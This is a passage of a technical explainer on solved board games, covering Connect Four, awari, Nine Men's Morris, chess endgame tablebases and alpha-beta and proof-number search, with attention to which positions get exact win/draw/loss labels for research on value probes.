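One of the examples distributed with the program shows how much the distances add. These are the two lowest rows after three plies, with O to move:

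```
. . . O . . .
. . X X . . .
```

X started in the centre, which is a winning move, but X's second disc, placed beside the first, gives O a winning position. The table lists two winning moves for O, one on either side of X's pair, and five losing ones. According to the search, the winning moves take 37 plies to win, but the losing moves lose in only 4 because X can make three in a row with both ends open.

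Böck also computed distances for all 184,275 positions at ply 8, which took a little over five hours on 16 cores, or about 1.6 core-seconds per position. At that rate, computing distances is practical for hundreds of thousands of positions, but not for the trillions in the whole game.

### Awari, Nine Men's Morris and small chess boards

In awari, players sow 48 stones around twelve pits, and whoever captures more stones wins. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) computed the score under perfect play for all 889,063,398,406 positions and found that the game is a draw. They ran retrograde analysis on the whole game, which took 51 hours on 144 processors. Others had built tables for positions with up to 40 stones and tried searching forward from the start of the game, but the search did not reach the tables often enough.

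Positions in awari can repeat, and the rules then divide the remaining stones evenly, so retrograde analysis has to deal with many possible scores. Gévay and Danner describe a general method that first labels the positions with the most extreme scores, treating all less extreme scores as draws, and then works inwards towards zero.

The awari table takes up 778 GB, or seven bits per position, enough to store any margin from −48 to +48. Its labels are therefore finer than those in Böck's table, but it uses more than forty times the storage per position. The university's record for a fuller paper by Romein and Bal, *Solving the Game of Awari using Parallel Retrograde Analysis* (2003), lists a database of game scores deposited in 2024.

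Romein and Bal used their results to check eight games between two leading programs, Marvin and Softwari, at the 2000 Computer Olympiad. Marvin had chosen a best move 82 percent of the time and Softwari 87 percent, and the average move lost about a quarter of a stone. In the deciding game, Marvin made 13 wrong moves and still won. Labels based on these programs' choices or on the results of their games would have contained many errors, even though both programs had complete tables for positions with 34 or fewer stones.

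Nine Men's Morris is much smaller. Each player places nine stones on a board of 24 points and then slides them along the lines, capturing an enemy stone for every row of three. Ralph Gasser strongly solved the sliding phase in the 1990s and showed that the game is a draw. The tables of Gévay and Danner also cover the placing phase and contain about 27 billion positions in total. The player to move wins 53.6 percent of them, draws 22.3 percent and loses 24.1 percent, and the longest forced win takes 206 plies. This total counts symmetrical positions once and omits those with Black to move, since swapping the colours gives a position with the same value. Böck counts mirror images separately, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

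Chess on a 3×3 board has no agreed starting position, so a definition of a strong solution based on reachable positions is hard to apply. Kirill Kryukov's solution covers every legal arrangement of the standard pieces, which makes it strong in Allis's original sense. *3x3 Chess* (2004) gives the total as 304,545,552 legal positions. Another figure, 54,687,564 unique positions, is probably lower because it counts symmetrical boards as one. The longest forced mate takes 16 moves. Kryukov later solved the 3×4 board as well, with about 167 billion positions.

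Researchers can strongly solve a game without saving a complete table of its values. Irving (2014), in *Pentago is a first player win*, ran retrograde analysis on pentago, which has about 3 × 10^15 positions, in four hours on a supercomputer. The program kept its intermediate results in memory and wrote only a small part of them to disk, so for most positions, a researcher who wants the value has to compute it again.

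### Ultra-strong solutions

A strong solution secures the game-theoretic value but does not rank the moves that preserve it. In Nine Men's Morris, a program can therefore only choose at random among the drawing moves, so it draws many games even against novices. To address this, Gévay and Danner computed what they call an ultra-strong solution, which also improves the chances of doing better than the game-theoretic value against an opponent who makes mistakes.

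Their method ranks the draws. It divides the positions into groups according to how many stones each player has on the board and how many each has left to place. In the groups where play can settle, it scores a group s for the player to move by

(W(s) + L(s′) + D(s)/2 + D(s′)/2) / (T(s) + T(s′)),

where s′ is the same group with the players' stone counts swapped, W, L and D are the numbers of wins, losses and draws, and T is the total. A high score means that many nearby positions are good for that player. With six stones against three, all placed, the larger side wins 40 percent of the positions in which it is to move and loses none. The program converts the scores to ranks and uses a form of retrograde analysis to find which group each draw ends up in if both players aim for the best rank. It then prefers draws that lead to groups where the opponent is more likely to go wrong.

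This worked well against imperfect players. Against an alpha-beta program that examined 100,000 to 200,000 positions per move, the strong solution won 17 percent of its games and the ultra-strong one won 57 percent. Against a version that searched eight times as many positions, the strong solution won 12 percent and the ultra-strong one won 25 percent. On a website for human players, the ultra-strong program beat opponents with the title of master in 18 of 36 games, compared with 11 of 47 for the strong one.

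Despite the name, an "ultra-strong" solution proves only whether each position is a win, draw or loss, not the ranks added to those values. Gévay and Danner lowered the rank of one group by hand because the program then won more games, and an alternative ranking based on the difference in stones did about as well overall. The ranks might still help a researcher test whether a network tracks practical chances in drawn positions, although 64 percent of the draws in standard Nine Men's Morris have the neutral rank of 0.

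## Endgame tablebases: complete values for one part of an unsolved game

Nobody has proved whether perfect play in chess leads to a win for White, a draw or a win for Black. Yet anyone can look up the exact value of nearly every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting kings and pawns. These values come from an endgame tablebase, which lists the value of all positions with at most a given number of pieces.

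### Why the endings can be solved separately

The minimax value of a position depends only on the positions that can follow it. A solver can therefore evaluate a set of positions without considering the rest of the game if the set is closed under legal moves, meaning that no legal move leads out of it. Chess positions with at most seven pieces form such a set because no move adds a piece. A capture removes one, and a promotion only replaces a pawn with another piece.

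The last plies of Connect Four are closed in the same way, but they contain most of the game's positions because the board fills up. In chess the board empties, so a solver can start with a small closed set and add one piece at a time. Kryukov's *Number of Unique Legal Positions (NULP) in chess endgames* gives the exact number of positions for each number of pieces, and *Number of Chess endgames* lists the material classes, the combinations of pieces that the two sides can have.

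| Pieces | Positions | Share with castling rights | Material classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 368,079 | 0.057% | 5 |
| 4 | 125,246,598 | 0.090% | 30 |
| 5 | 25,912,594,054 | 0.116% | 110 |
| 6 | 3,787,154,440,416 | 0.138% | 365 |
| 7 | 423,836,835,667,331 | 0.159% | 1,001 |
| 8 | 38,176,306,877,748,245 | 0.179% | 2,520 |

Two boards count as the same position if mirroring, rotating or swapping colours turns one into the other without changing the value, so one position can represent up to 16 boards.

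### Building the tables class by class

The name of a material class lists the pieces of each side. KRPvKR, for example, is king, rook and pawn against king and rook, with either colour as the stronger side. A program can solve this class only after it has solved every class that a single move can lead to:

- If Black captures the pawn or the rook, the result is KRvKR or KPvKR. If White captures the rook, it is KRPvK.
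- If the pawn promotes, the result is KQRvKR, KRRvKR, KRBvKR or KRNvKR.
- If the pawn captures the rook as it promotes, the result is KQRvK, KRRvK, KRBvK or KRNvK.

Within KRPvKR itself, the program runs retrograde analysis, starting from checkmates and from moves into the eleven finished classes.

Programs generally solve classes with fewer pieces first and, for each number of pieces, start with those without pawns, then those with one pawn, and so on. Lichess' *Op1*, an account of the newest tables by the free chess site that hosts them, explains how quickly the requirements grow. To solve KRPPPvKRP, a program needs 175 eight-piece classes, including that one. Each pawn can remain a pawn or become a queen, rook, bishop or knight, which gives 35 combinations for White's three pawns and five possibilities for Black's one. Considering only promotions to a queen would reduce the total to eight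 classes, but some values would be wrong because promoting to a lesser piece is occasionally the only way to win or draw.

Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the seven-piece Syzygy tables in 2018, using a program that de Man had written for up to six pieces. According to revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, the work took five months on two machines, one of which had 384 processor threads and more than a terabyte of memory. The tables take up 18.4 TB, or about 0.35 bits per position. A Moscow group had computed seven-piece tables on the Lomonosov supercomputer in 2012 but left out the endings in which one side has only a king.

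An error in one class would spread to every class that depends on it, so the tables need to be checked. The documentation of de Man's original program, *syzygy1/tb*, describes separate programs that test finished tables for consistency and should detect hardware errors. For technical reasons, they could not test classes with pawns in which both sides have the same material, such as KPvKP. Users can also compare their copies with published checksums, which detects damage to a file but not a mistake in the original computation.

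### What the tables store

The simplest tables store only WDL values. Others add a distance, and Lichess describes three common ways to measure it:

- DTM, or depth to mate, counts the moves until checkmate.
- DTC, or depth to conversion, stops counting at the first capture or promotion that leaves the win intact, if one comes before mate.
- DTZ, or depth to zeroing, stops at any pawn move that keeps the win, as well as at captures and mate. Captures and pawn moves are "zeroing" because they reset the counter for the fifty-move rule.

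The measures can differ greatly for the same position. The longest known forced mate with seven pieces takes 549 moves and starts with queen and pawn against rook, bishop and knight. According to ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), White promotes the pawn to a knight after six moves, and the difficult part begins there. DTM counts the whole line, while DTC restarts at the promotion.

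Syzygy has one WDL file and one DTZ file for each class. DTZ is a poor measure of how close a player is to winning, because it can fall to one just before a pawn move and then jump to a high number. A network might therefore represent the distance to mate even if a probe fails to predict DTZ from it. The stored DTZ can also be one ply too low, because the format rounds some values to save space. According to the python-chess library's manual, *Syzygy endgame tablebase probing*, the format never rounds where this would change the result.

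Gomboc and Shelton, in *Chess endgame compression via logic minimization*, point out that Syzygy also saves space by deliberately storing misleading values, which compress better, for some positions with legal captures. Reading the WDL files directly is therefore unsafe. The correct procedure is to search the captures first and combine their values with the stored one. Standard lookup code does this automatically, but it needs the tables for all the classes that captures and promotions can lead to.

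Labeling with such code is fast. Gomboc and Shelton looked up ten million random four-piece positions in Syzygy and averaged 138 microseconds per position, so a million labels would take a little over two minutes. Lookups in larger tables are slower because most of the data stays on disk. A small study needs little storage, since all the tables up to five pieces fit in less than 1 GB. The six-piece tables add about 150 GB.

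### Wins that the fifty-move rule turns into draws

Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves in a row, or 100 plies in total, without a capture or a pawn move. Since July 2014, the game has also ended in a draw automatically, without a claim, after 75 such moves by each side or when a position occurs for the fifth time. These automatic draws make chess finite, and *The maximum length of a chess game under the 2023 FIDE Laws* (2026) proves that no game can last longer than 17,697 plies.

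Some forced wins take too long to complete under the fifty-move rule. In one seven-piece position, Black can hold out for 1,034 plies before White makes a winning capture, so under the rule Black could claim a draw long before then. This happens with as few as five pieces, for example in some positions with two bishops against a knight.

De Man's format therefore distinguishes five outcomes. A "cursed win" is a position in which one side can force mate but the other can claim a draw first, and a "blessed loss" is the same situation from the defender's side. The library returns them as numbers, from the viewpoint of the player to move:

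| Stored outcome | Number | Value with the rule | Value without the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | 2 | Win | Win |
| Cursed win | 1 | Draw | Win |
| Draw | 0 | Draw | Draw |
| Blessed loss | −1 | Draw | Loss |
| Loss | −2 | Loss | Loss |

Chess with the rule and chess without it are different games, and the same table provides exact labels for both. A researcher should use the labels that match the rules of the network's training games.

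A win can be cursed even when the next capture is close. If White can force a winning capture within three plies, but the resulting ending takes more than 100 plies without another zeroing move, the original position is cursed too. The program that builds the tables has to carry this information back from class to class.

The stored outcomes assume that the counter is at zero, as it is immediately after a capture or pawn move, but in a real game it may be higher. Suppose the table gives White a win with a DTZ of 30 plies. If the players have already made 60 plies without a zeroing move, White makes the next one at ply 90 and still wins. If they have made 80, the defender can claim a draw at ply 100, before White's zeroing move, so the position's true value is a draw. A forum thread, *7-men Syzygy attempt*, explains that the DTZ allows this correction without a separate entry for every value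 of the counter. Tables of depth to mate under the fifty-move rule need several values per position. An early instalment of *Chess Endgame News* describes a set of these tables by Galen Huntington that covers mainly endings with fewer than six pieces.

Researchers who take positions from game records can avoid most of these difficulties by setting the counter to zero, both for the lookup and in the network's input if the network receives the counter. This changes the position, but the label is then exact for the position the network evaluates.

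### Castling, en passant and repetition

Syzygy omits every position in which a player still has the right to castle. The usual count of 423.8 trillion seven-piece positions includes about 672 billion of these, so the tables cover slightly fewer than that. Kryukov thinks these positions were probably omitted because indexing them takes extra work, since they would add very little to the tables' size.

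The remaining set is still closed, because a player who has lost the right to castle never regains it. En passant is different because the capture is available for one ply after an enemy pawn advances two squares, so an ordinary position can turn into one with an en passant capture. A table without these positions, which Syzygy includes, would give wrong values for some of the others.

Tablebases also leave out the record of earlier positions, although a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. Kryukov argues that this omission is safe because a side that plays a won position perfectly never needs to repeat it, and repetition in a drawn position doesn't change the result. The argument works if the game starts from the position in the table. In a long game, however, positions on the winning side's path to mate may already have occurred twice, and reaching one again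 would let the defender claim a draw. Determining the value of a position in such a game requires the game record as well as the table.

### Eight pieces

Eight pieces allow about 90 times as many positions as seven. A full set of eight-piece tables would need roughly 1.7 petabytes at Syzygy's density. Lichess wrote in February 2026 that full eight-piece tables "are not on the horizon".

It does, however, provide a large subset that Marc Bourzutschky computed and that he and Niklas Fiekas put online in 2025. The subset, called op1, contains positions with at least one opposing pair, which is a white pawn and a black pawn on the same file, each in the other's way. White pawns move up the board and black pawns move down, so a white pawn on a2 and a black pawn on a7 are an opposing pair, even though they are far apart. A white pawn on a3 and a black pawn on a2 are not an opposing pair, because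 they have already passed each other.

Neither pawn of an opposing pair can promote unless a capture happens first, and the pair remains if another pawn promotes. A move without a capture therefore leads to another op1 position, and a capture leads to a seven-piece position with a known value. So Bourzutschky could solve op1 without first solving the eight-piece classes with no pawns or one pawn, as the usual order would require.

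The restriction also reduces the number of positions. Two pawns of opposite colours can stand on the board in 2,256 ways, but only 120 of these are opposing pairs. The op1 tables contain about 5.0 × 10^14 positions, or 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions, and take up 63 TiB. They exclude endings in which one side has only a king and a pawn.

Op1 stores DTC, which does not account for the fifty-move rule. A win in the table is an exact label for chess without the rule, but with the rule the result may be a win or a draw. Until someone settles which, the researcher knows only that the side with the forced mate gets at least a draw. Documentation for Lichess' tablebase server, *lila-tablebase* (2018), lists "maybe-win", "maybe-loss" and "unknown" among the answers a lookup can return. A study that needs exact labels under the fifty-move rule should discard positions with these answers.

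The same idea extends to nine-piece positions with two opposing pairs, which can be solved from the op1 tables if every capture leads to an op1 position. This condition is necessary because a pawn from one pair can sometimes capture a pawn from the other and break up both. Bourzutschky and Fiekas have computed such tables for positions with no pawns outside the two pairs. Memory is not the main obstacle. In the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (2026), de Man estimated that op1 needs 82.5 GB of memory if the program fixes the squares of one pair at a time, while nine pieces with two pairs should need only 1.2 GB, because fixing both pairs leaves five other pieces to place instead of six. He asked why nobody was continuing to ten pieces with three pairs and eleven with four.

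### How much of chess this covers

Within their limits, the seven-piece tables are as complete as Böck's table for Connect Four. But Böck's table includes the empty board, while the chess tables cover only positions where at least 25 of the 32 pieces have been captured, so they contain no opening or middlegame positions.

Tablebases cover only a tiny fraction of chess positions. Kryukov quotes Tromp's upper bound of 2^155, or about 5 × 10^46, for the number of positions in the whole game. If the true number is close to that, the seven-piece tables contain about one position in 10^32. *An upper bound for the number of chess diagrams* (2021) puts the number of legal diagrams without promotion at under 4 × 10^37. Even that bound is about 10^23 times the number of seven-piece positions.

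The tables also contain many positions that no sensible game would reach. In 126 of the 1,001 seven-piece classes, a lone king faces a king and five other pieces, which may all be queens. ChessBase reports that the longest win Bourzutschky found in eight-piece endings without pawns takes 584 moves. In that ending, one side has two bishops on squares of the same colour, which is legal only if that side has promoted a pawn to a bishop.

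Some positions in the tables may be unreachable from the start of a game. Kryukov explains that checking every position for reachability would take far too much computation, so builders use simpler tests of legality. The tables are therefore closer to Allis's original idea of a strong solution, or to the extended solution of Nine Men's Morris, than to a solution that covers only reachable positions. An unreachable position still has an exact value because the rules determine how play can continue from it.

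Random legal positions differ from those that occur in games. In *Tablebase suggestion*, de Man observes that the more pieces a random position has, the more likely it is that the best move is a capture that wins material. In games between competent players, pieces usually defend each other. The op1 tables contain 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice, because the game begins with eight opposing pairs of pawns and at least one pair often survives.

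The tables can also show when the result of a real game differed from the exact value of a position reached in it. Lichess gives the example of a 1976 game between Tigran Petrosian and Viktor Korchnoi, which ended in a draw after reaching an eight-piece position that is a win for White.

### Proving values above the limit

A forward search can prove exact values for some positions with more pieces than the tables cover. Suppose White is to move in an eight-piece position outside op1. If a capture leads to a seven-piece position that is lost for Black, White has a proven win.

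If the best capture leads to a draw, the search has proved only that White's position is worth at least a draw. Proving an exact draw or a loss takes more work, because the search has to find a good enough reply for Black to every move White has.

The fifty-move rule causes little trouble here. The number of pieces falls only through captures, so the search always enters the tables just after a capture, when the rule's move counter is at zero, which is the condition the stored values were computed for. The program still has to check that the moves before the capture stay within the limit.

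Forward search works well when captures or checks force the play, but poorly when both sides have many quiet moves. In the extreme case of the win that takes 1,034 plies, a forward search with only six-piece tables would have to follow every defence until a capture led into the tables. Retrograde analysis avoids this by computing each position's value once, however many lines of play pass through it.

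Some programs combine the two approaches for a single position. FinalGen, which Pedro Pérez Romero developed in 2012, builds a table for a specific ending in which each side has exactly one piece besides its king and pawns. It was the first program to solve a position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov, where Black had only one drawing move. The op1 tables later confirmed the result. FinalGen must build a new table for each new position, so it is better suited to solving individual positions than to labeling large sets of them.

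Chess engines also search forward into the tables, but their output is not always exact. Gomboc and Shelton note that an engine can pass an exact score back from a tablebase position to earlier ones. However, the value of the position where the search starts is still an estimate if it also depends on the engine's estimate of some other position. A researcher who wants exact labels needs a search that tracks which values it has proved.

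A search can prove a win without tablebases if it finds a forced checkmate, even in a middlegame with many pieces. But in most positions with many pieces, too few lines reach a forced mate or a tablebase position for the search to prove anything. Checkers has fewer positions than chess, and its databases cover positions with up to ten pieces, which was enough for a forward search to connect them to the start of the game.

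## Why a weak solution leaves most positions with a bound or no value

In the tic-tac-toe example, a program could stop searching once it had found a winning move. Alpha-beta search extends this shortcut to cases where the best result so far is only a draw. Nobody could have solved checkers or Othello even weakly without alpha-beta search, but it leaves most positions with only a bound or no value.

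### A tree of seven positions

Call the player to move at the start Max and the opponent Min. Score every position from Max's viewpoint, with +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Max picks the move with the highest value and Min the move with the lowest. Suppose the whole game is this small:

```
R   Max to move
├── A   Min to move
│   ├── A1   draw
│   └── A2   win for Max
└── B   Min to move
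    ├── B1   draw
    └── B2   (result not yet known to the program)
```

The program tracks two numbers as it searches. Based on the moves examined so far, alpha is the result Max can get, and beta is the result Min can hold Max to. They start at −1 and +1, the two ends of the scale.

The program examines A first. A1 is a draw and A2 is a win for Max, so Min will choose A1, and A is worth exactly 0. Max can now get a draw from R by moving to A, so alpha rises to 0.

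At B, the first reply leads to B1, which is another draw. Min could choose it, so B is worth at most 0 to Max, who already has 0 from A. B2 cannot make B better than A, so the program skips it, which is called a cutoff. The program has proven that R is a draw by examining three of the four final positions.

The middle column of this table shows what the search has established. The last column shows how the marks change if B1 is a loss for Max instead of a draw.

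| Position | B1 is a draw | B1 is a loss |
|---|---|---|
| R | Exact: draw | Exact: draw |
| A | Exact: draw | Exact: draw |
| A1 | Exact: draw | Exact: draw |
| A2 | Exact: win | Exact: win |
| B | Bound: at most a draw | Exact: loss |
| B1 | Exact: draw | Exact: loss |
| B2 | Unlabelled | Unlabelled |

When B1 is a draw, B is a loss for Max if B2 is a loss, and a draw otherwise. The search does not determine which, because R is a draw in both cases. When B1 is a loss, B is at most a loss, and since no result is lower, B is exactly a loss, even though the program has examined only one of its two replies.

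The order of the search also affects which positions get exact values. Suppose B1 is a draw, B2 is a win for Max, and the program starts with B. It must examine both replies to find that B is exactly a draw. When it moves on to A, the draw at A1 causes a cutoff, so A gets only an upper bound and A2 gets no value. Plaat (2026) points out in *Learning to Play* that the order of moves changes the amount of work but never the value of the starting position.

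Solvers usually store their results in a table to avoid searching the same position twice. Plaat describes entries that contain a value and a flag showing whether the value is exact or a bound. The solver sets the flag by comparing the result with the values alpha and beta had when the search of that position began. A result between them is exact, a result at or below alpha is an upper bound, and a result at or above beta is a lower bound. In the first version of the example, the entries for A and B both contain the number 0, but A's flag is "exact" and B's is "upper bound". A researcher who exported the numbers without the flags would label B a draw when it might be a loss.

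### The minimal proof tree

A proof that Max gets at least a draw is a strategy for Max. It needs only one good move at each of Max's turns, because Max chooses the move, but it must cover every legal reply at each of Min's turns. A proof that Max gets at most a draw is a strategy for Min, so it needs only one reply at each of Min's turns but must cover every legal move at each of Max's.

In the example, Max's strategy is to move to A, so its tree contains R, A, A1 and A2. Min's strategy is to answer A with A1 and B with B1, so its tree contains R, A, A1, B and B1. Together, the two trees form the minimal proof tree, which contains six of the seven positions. Researchers often call the tree of Max's strategy a "min solution tree" because its value is the minimum of its final positions. *Research Re* (2024), a thesis on game-tree search, calls this name confusing.

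The saving is much larger in a longer game. Suppose every position has b legal moves and the game lasts d plies, so that there are b^d lines of play. In the tree of one player's strategy, the number of lines grows by a factor of b only at the other player's turns, which are half of the total. If d is even, each strategy therefore covers b^(d/2) lines. The two have one line in common, so the minimal proof tree has

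2b^(d/2) − 1

lines. If d is odd, Max has one more turn than Min, and the total is b^((d+1)/2) + b^((d−1)/2) − 1. The seven-position tree has b = 2 and d = 2, which gives the three final positions that the program examined. With ten moves per position and six plies, the minimal tree has 1,999 lines out of a million.

Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, introduced this minimal tree and proved that no search method can establish the value of such a game with a smaller one. Alpha-beta achieves the minimum if it always examines the best move first. With the worst ordering, it examines all b^d lines.

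The formula counts lines of play, but a researcher who needs labels is more interested in the positions along the way. The game with ten moves and six plies has 111,111 positions in which somebody still has to move. If the game is a draw, the minimal proof divides them like this:

| What the proof has to establish | Positions |
|---|---|
| Exactly a draw | 6 |
| At least a draw for Max | 216 |
| At most a draw for Max | 1,215 |
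| Nothing | 109,674 |

Almost 99 percent of the positions get no value, and nearly all of the rest get only a bound. Upper bounds outnumber lower bounds because Min's strategy must include a reply to each of Max's ten opening moves, while Max's strategy contains only one opening move. These figures cover only the minimum needed for a proof. Some bounded positions may turn out to be exact wins or losses, as B did when B1 was a loss.

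In longer games, a far smaller share of positions has an exact value or a bound. For Othello, the number of lines to check would shrink from an estimated 10^58 to about 2 × 10^29. Checking those at a billion lines per second would still take around six trillion years, so the Othello proof also needed other ways to reduce the search.

Recognising positions that occur in more than one line is one such saving. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, measured its effect with tournament programs that searched to a fixed depth. It shrank the minimal tree by a factor of about four in chess at nine plies and nine in checkers at fifteen plies. The programs also ordered their moves well. In deeply searched parts of the tree, the first move they tried caused more than 90 percent of the cutoffs.

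Plaat and colleagues also note that several moves may each be able to cause the same cutoff. In chess, for example, a series of checks leaves the opponent few replies, so a program can search far fewer positions after the checks than after a quiet move that works equally well. A program that tries the quiet move first normally never examines the checks. Two correct weak solutions of the same game can therefore give values to different sets of positions, and improving the solver tends to reduce the number of positions it labels.

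### Forced wins provide only one class

If Max can force a win, the proof doesn't need a strategy for Min, because Max cannot do better than win. According to *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers*, by Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues, the proof tree must contain the starting position, at least one move at each of Max's turns and every move at each of Min's, and all of its finished positions must be wins for Max.

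Every position in this tree is therefore a win for Max, because the subtree starting at that position meets the same conditions as the whole tree and so proves the win. This gives every position in the proof an exact WDL value, but that value is always a win for Max.

A minimal proof of Connect Four contains only positions that the first player wins, although that player loses nearly half of the positions in Böck's table.

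Recording each value from the viewpoint of the player to move makes the problem harder to notice. Positions with Max to move are then labeled +1 and those with Min to move −1. The data appear to contain both wins and losses, but the label depends only on whose turn it is, so a value probe could predict it perfectly without any information about who is winning.

A solver rarely tries the winning move first in every position. Before finding it, the solver may prove that some of Max's other moves lead to draws or losses, and these positions would add the missing classes. But the proof doesn't need them, so the published solution can omit them. The solver may also abandon an unpromising move before proving anything about it.

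### Drawn games provide exact draws along one line

A proof of a draw needs a strategy for each player. Assume both are deterministic, meaning each gives a single move whenever its player has to choose. Any position that can arise while Max follows the first strategy is worth at least a draw to Max, because the rest of the strategy still secures one. Likewise, any position that can arise while Min follows the second strategy is worth at most a draw to Max.

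A position gets both bounds only if it is in both trees. In a tree, only one sequence of moves leads to each position, so if a position is in both trees, both players must have followed their strategies on every move leading to it. The positions with both bounds are therefore those of the single game in which both players follow their strategies from the start. In the seven-position example, these are R, A and A1.

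Plaat calls this line the critical path and defines it as the intersection of the two trees. Takizawa similarly says that a weak solution certifies the starting position and at least one optimal line of play. In tic-tac-toe, where a drawn game always fills the board, the two strategies prove exact draws for only ten positions, including the empty board.

Away from this line, a proof can still contain exact wins and losses. If Min makes a losing mistake and Max's strategy then forces a win, the tree below the mistake proves that win. But a strategy for a drawn game doesn't have to win after a mistake. If X's strategy blocks instead of winning in the earlier tic-tac-toe position, its tree proves only that X has at least a draw, although a one-ply search would prove the win.

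Positions that can be reached through more than one order of moves can add exact draws. Suppose Max plays a and c, Min plays b, and the orders a, b, c and c, b, a lead to the same position. Max's strategy starts with a and answers b with c, so the position is in Max's tree and is at least a draw for Max. Min's strategy answers c with b, and Max can then play a, so the position is also in Min's tree and is at most a draw for Max. It is therefore an exact draw, even though it does not occur when both players follow their strategies, because Min's strategy answers a with a move other than b.

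To find these extra draws, a researcher has to merge the records of the two strategies by position and compare the bounds. The number of extra draws depends on the game. According to Plaat and colleagues, changing the order of moves often leads to the same position in chess and checkers, where a move affects few squares, but less often in Othello, where one move can flip many discs.

When a line of the proof reaches a position in an endgame database, that position has an exact value, even if the proof needed only a bound. A search that reaches these values can also establish exact values for some earlier positions, as with the chess tablebases. Without a database, searching further from a position with only a bound can sometimes determine its exact value, but this takes extra computation.

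Training a probe to predict only whether a position is lost for Max may not solve the problem of having a single class. The bound "at least a draw" answers this coarser question exactly, because it rules out a loss, but it gives every position in the tree of Max's strategy the same label, "not lost". In the tree of Min's strategy, a position with only the bound "at most a draw" has no label, because it may be a draw or a loss. The only examples of lost positions are those where the proof happens to establish an exact loss.

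### The same bound on different scales

B's value became exact when its upper bound reached the bottom of the scale. This happens often on the WDL scale, because two of its three results are at the ends. *Research Re* contrasts this with a scale from −1,000 to +1,000, where a move is unlikely to score exactly +1,000, so a program can seldom stop searching on the grounds that it has found the best possible result.

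Othello shows what this means for labels. Here are the conclusions that several proven statements about the margin allow:

| Proven about Max's margin | WDL value | Disc margin |
|---|---|---|
| At least +2 | Exact: win | From +2 to +64 |
| At least 0 | Draw or win | From 0 to +64 |
| Exactly 0 | Exact: draw | Exact: 0 |
| At most 0 | Draw or loss | From −64 to 0 |
| At most −2 | Exact: loss | From −64 to −2 |

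"At least a win" is a win, so the first row gives an exact label for a study of who wins but only a bound for a study of margins. A researcher who recorded the margin as +2 could be wrong by as much as 62 discs.

Switching to the other player's viewpoint reverses both the sign and the direction of a bound. If Max wins by at least two discs, Min's result is at most −2. A conversion that changes the sign but keeps the lower-bound flag would record Min's result as at least −2, which is false if Max wins by more than two discs.

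Solvers often look for bounds deliberately. In a null-window search, the program sets alpha and beta so close together that no possible result lies between them. The search shows only whether the value is above or below a chosen point, but it produces the most cutoffs possible. Plaat describes a program, MTD(f), that finds exact values by repeating such searches with different windows until the lower and upper bounds meet. If the only question is whether Max wins, the solver can stop after one search.

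Searching for the exact margin doesn't necessarily produce more WDL labels than searching only for a win. Suppose the best move at the start wins by exactly two discs. The solver must then show that no other move wins by more, which typically gives each of the others a bound of "at most +2". A move with that bound could still be a win, a draw or a loss. A search only for a win would have stopped at the first winning move and established nothing about the others.

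### Proof-number search

Alpha-beta does not suit every proof. Kishimoto and colleagues explain that solvers based on it are built on the implicit assumption that shallow proofs are easier to find, whereas many checkmate problems have narrow but very deep solutions. *Proof-Number Search* (Allis, van der Meulen and van den Herik, 1994) introduced a method with no depth limit, which continues wherever the proof seems to need the fewest additional positions. In his thesis, Allis applied proof-number search to go-moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, and to qubic, a three-dimensional game of four in a row. Later versions have found checkmates of more than a thousand moves in shogi (Japanese chess).

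The basic method answers one yes-or-no question at a time, such as whether Max can win. Each position has a proof number, which is the smallest number of unsettled positions at the edge of the search that would have to turn out well for Max to prove a "yes". Its disproof number is the smallest number that would have to turn out badly to prove a "no". An unexamined position starts with 1 for both. The program then calculates the numbers of earlier positions:

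- At Max's turns, the proof number is the smallest among the next positions, because one good move is enough. The disproof number is the sum of theirs, because every move has to fail.
- At Min's turns, the proof number is the sum and the disproof number is the smallest.

To choose what to examine next, the program starts at the root and moves to the position with the smallest proof number at Max's turns and the smallest disproof number at Min's.

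In the seven-position tree from earlier, with a draw at B1, the program has to determine whether Max can get at least a draw. Before the program examines any results, A has a proof number of 2, because both A1 and A2 have to succeed, and a disproof number of 1. B has the same numbers. Only one of R's two moves has to succeed, so R's proof number is 2, and its disproof number is 1 + 1 = 2. If the program breaks ties by taking the first move, it examines A1 and then A2. Both give Max at least a draw, so the answer is yes, and the program never examines B.

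The program then checks whether Max can win, counting draws as failures. A1 is a draw, which rules out a win at A, and B1 rules out a win at B. This proves that Max can't win from R, without searching B2. The first search proved that R and A are at least draws, and the second proved that R, A and B are at most draws. Together they give the same results as alpha-beta, with exact draws at R and A, an upper bound at B and no bound or value at B2.

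Proof-number search favours positions where few replies remain to be settled, so its proofs probably contain more forced play than ordinary games do. This would skew which positions are labelled, even where the labels are exact.

*Solving Checkers*, by Schaeffer, Björnsson and colleagues, describes a solver that combines the two methods. It first uses alpha-beta to estimate a position's value and then, if the result is close enough to matter, tries to prove it with a form of proof-number search. Before the proof search, the lower bound is a loss and the upper bound is a win, so nothing is known. If the solver proves a win, the lower bound rises to a win and the position is settled. If it disproves a win, the upper bound falls to a draw, and the solver uses any remaining time to find out whether the position is a loss. The bounds meet at a draw only if it disproves a loss too.

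If time runs out after the first disproof, the position stays recorded as "at most a draw". That bound may be enough for the larger proof, in which case the solver never has to return to the position.

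## What the checkers proof of 2007 and the Othello proof of 2023 label

Checkers and 8×8 Othello are among the largest games that anyone has claimed to solve. Both are weak solutions, and in both games perfect play leads to a draw. Jonathan Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta started work on checkers in 1989 and announced its proof in 2007. Hiroki Takizawa, of the Japanese company Preferred Networks, announced the Othello proof in 2023.

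In checkers, trillions of positions near the end of the game have exact labels, but hardly any earlier positions do. In Othello, the published labels are for positions in which the players have placed exactly 24 discs.

### The checkers databases

Each player in checkers starts with twelve pieces on the dark squares of an 8×8 board. An ordinary piece, also called a checker, moves diagonally forward. If it reaches the far side, it becomes a king, which can also move backward. Players capture enemy pieces by jumping over them, and must capture when they can.

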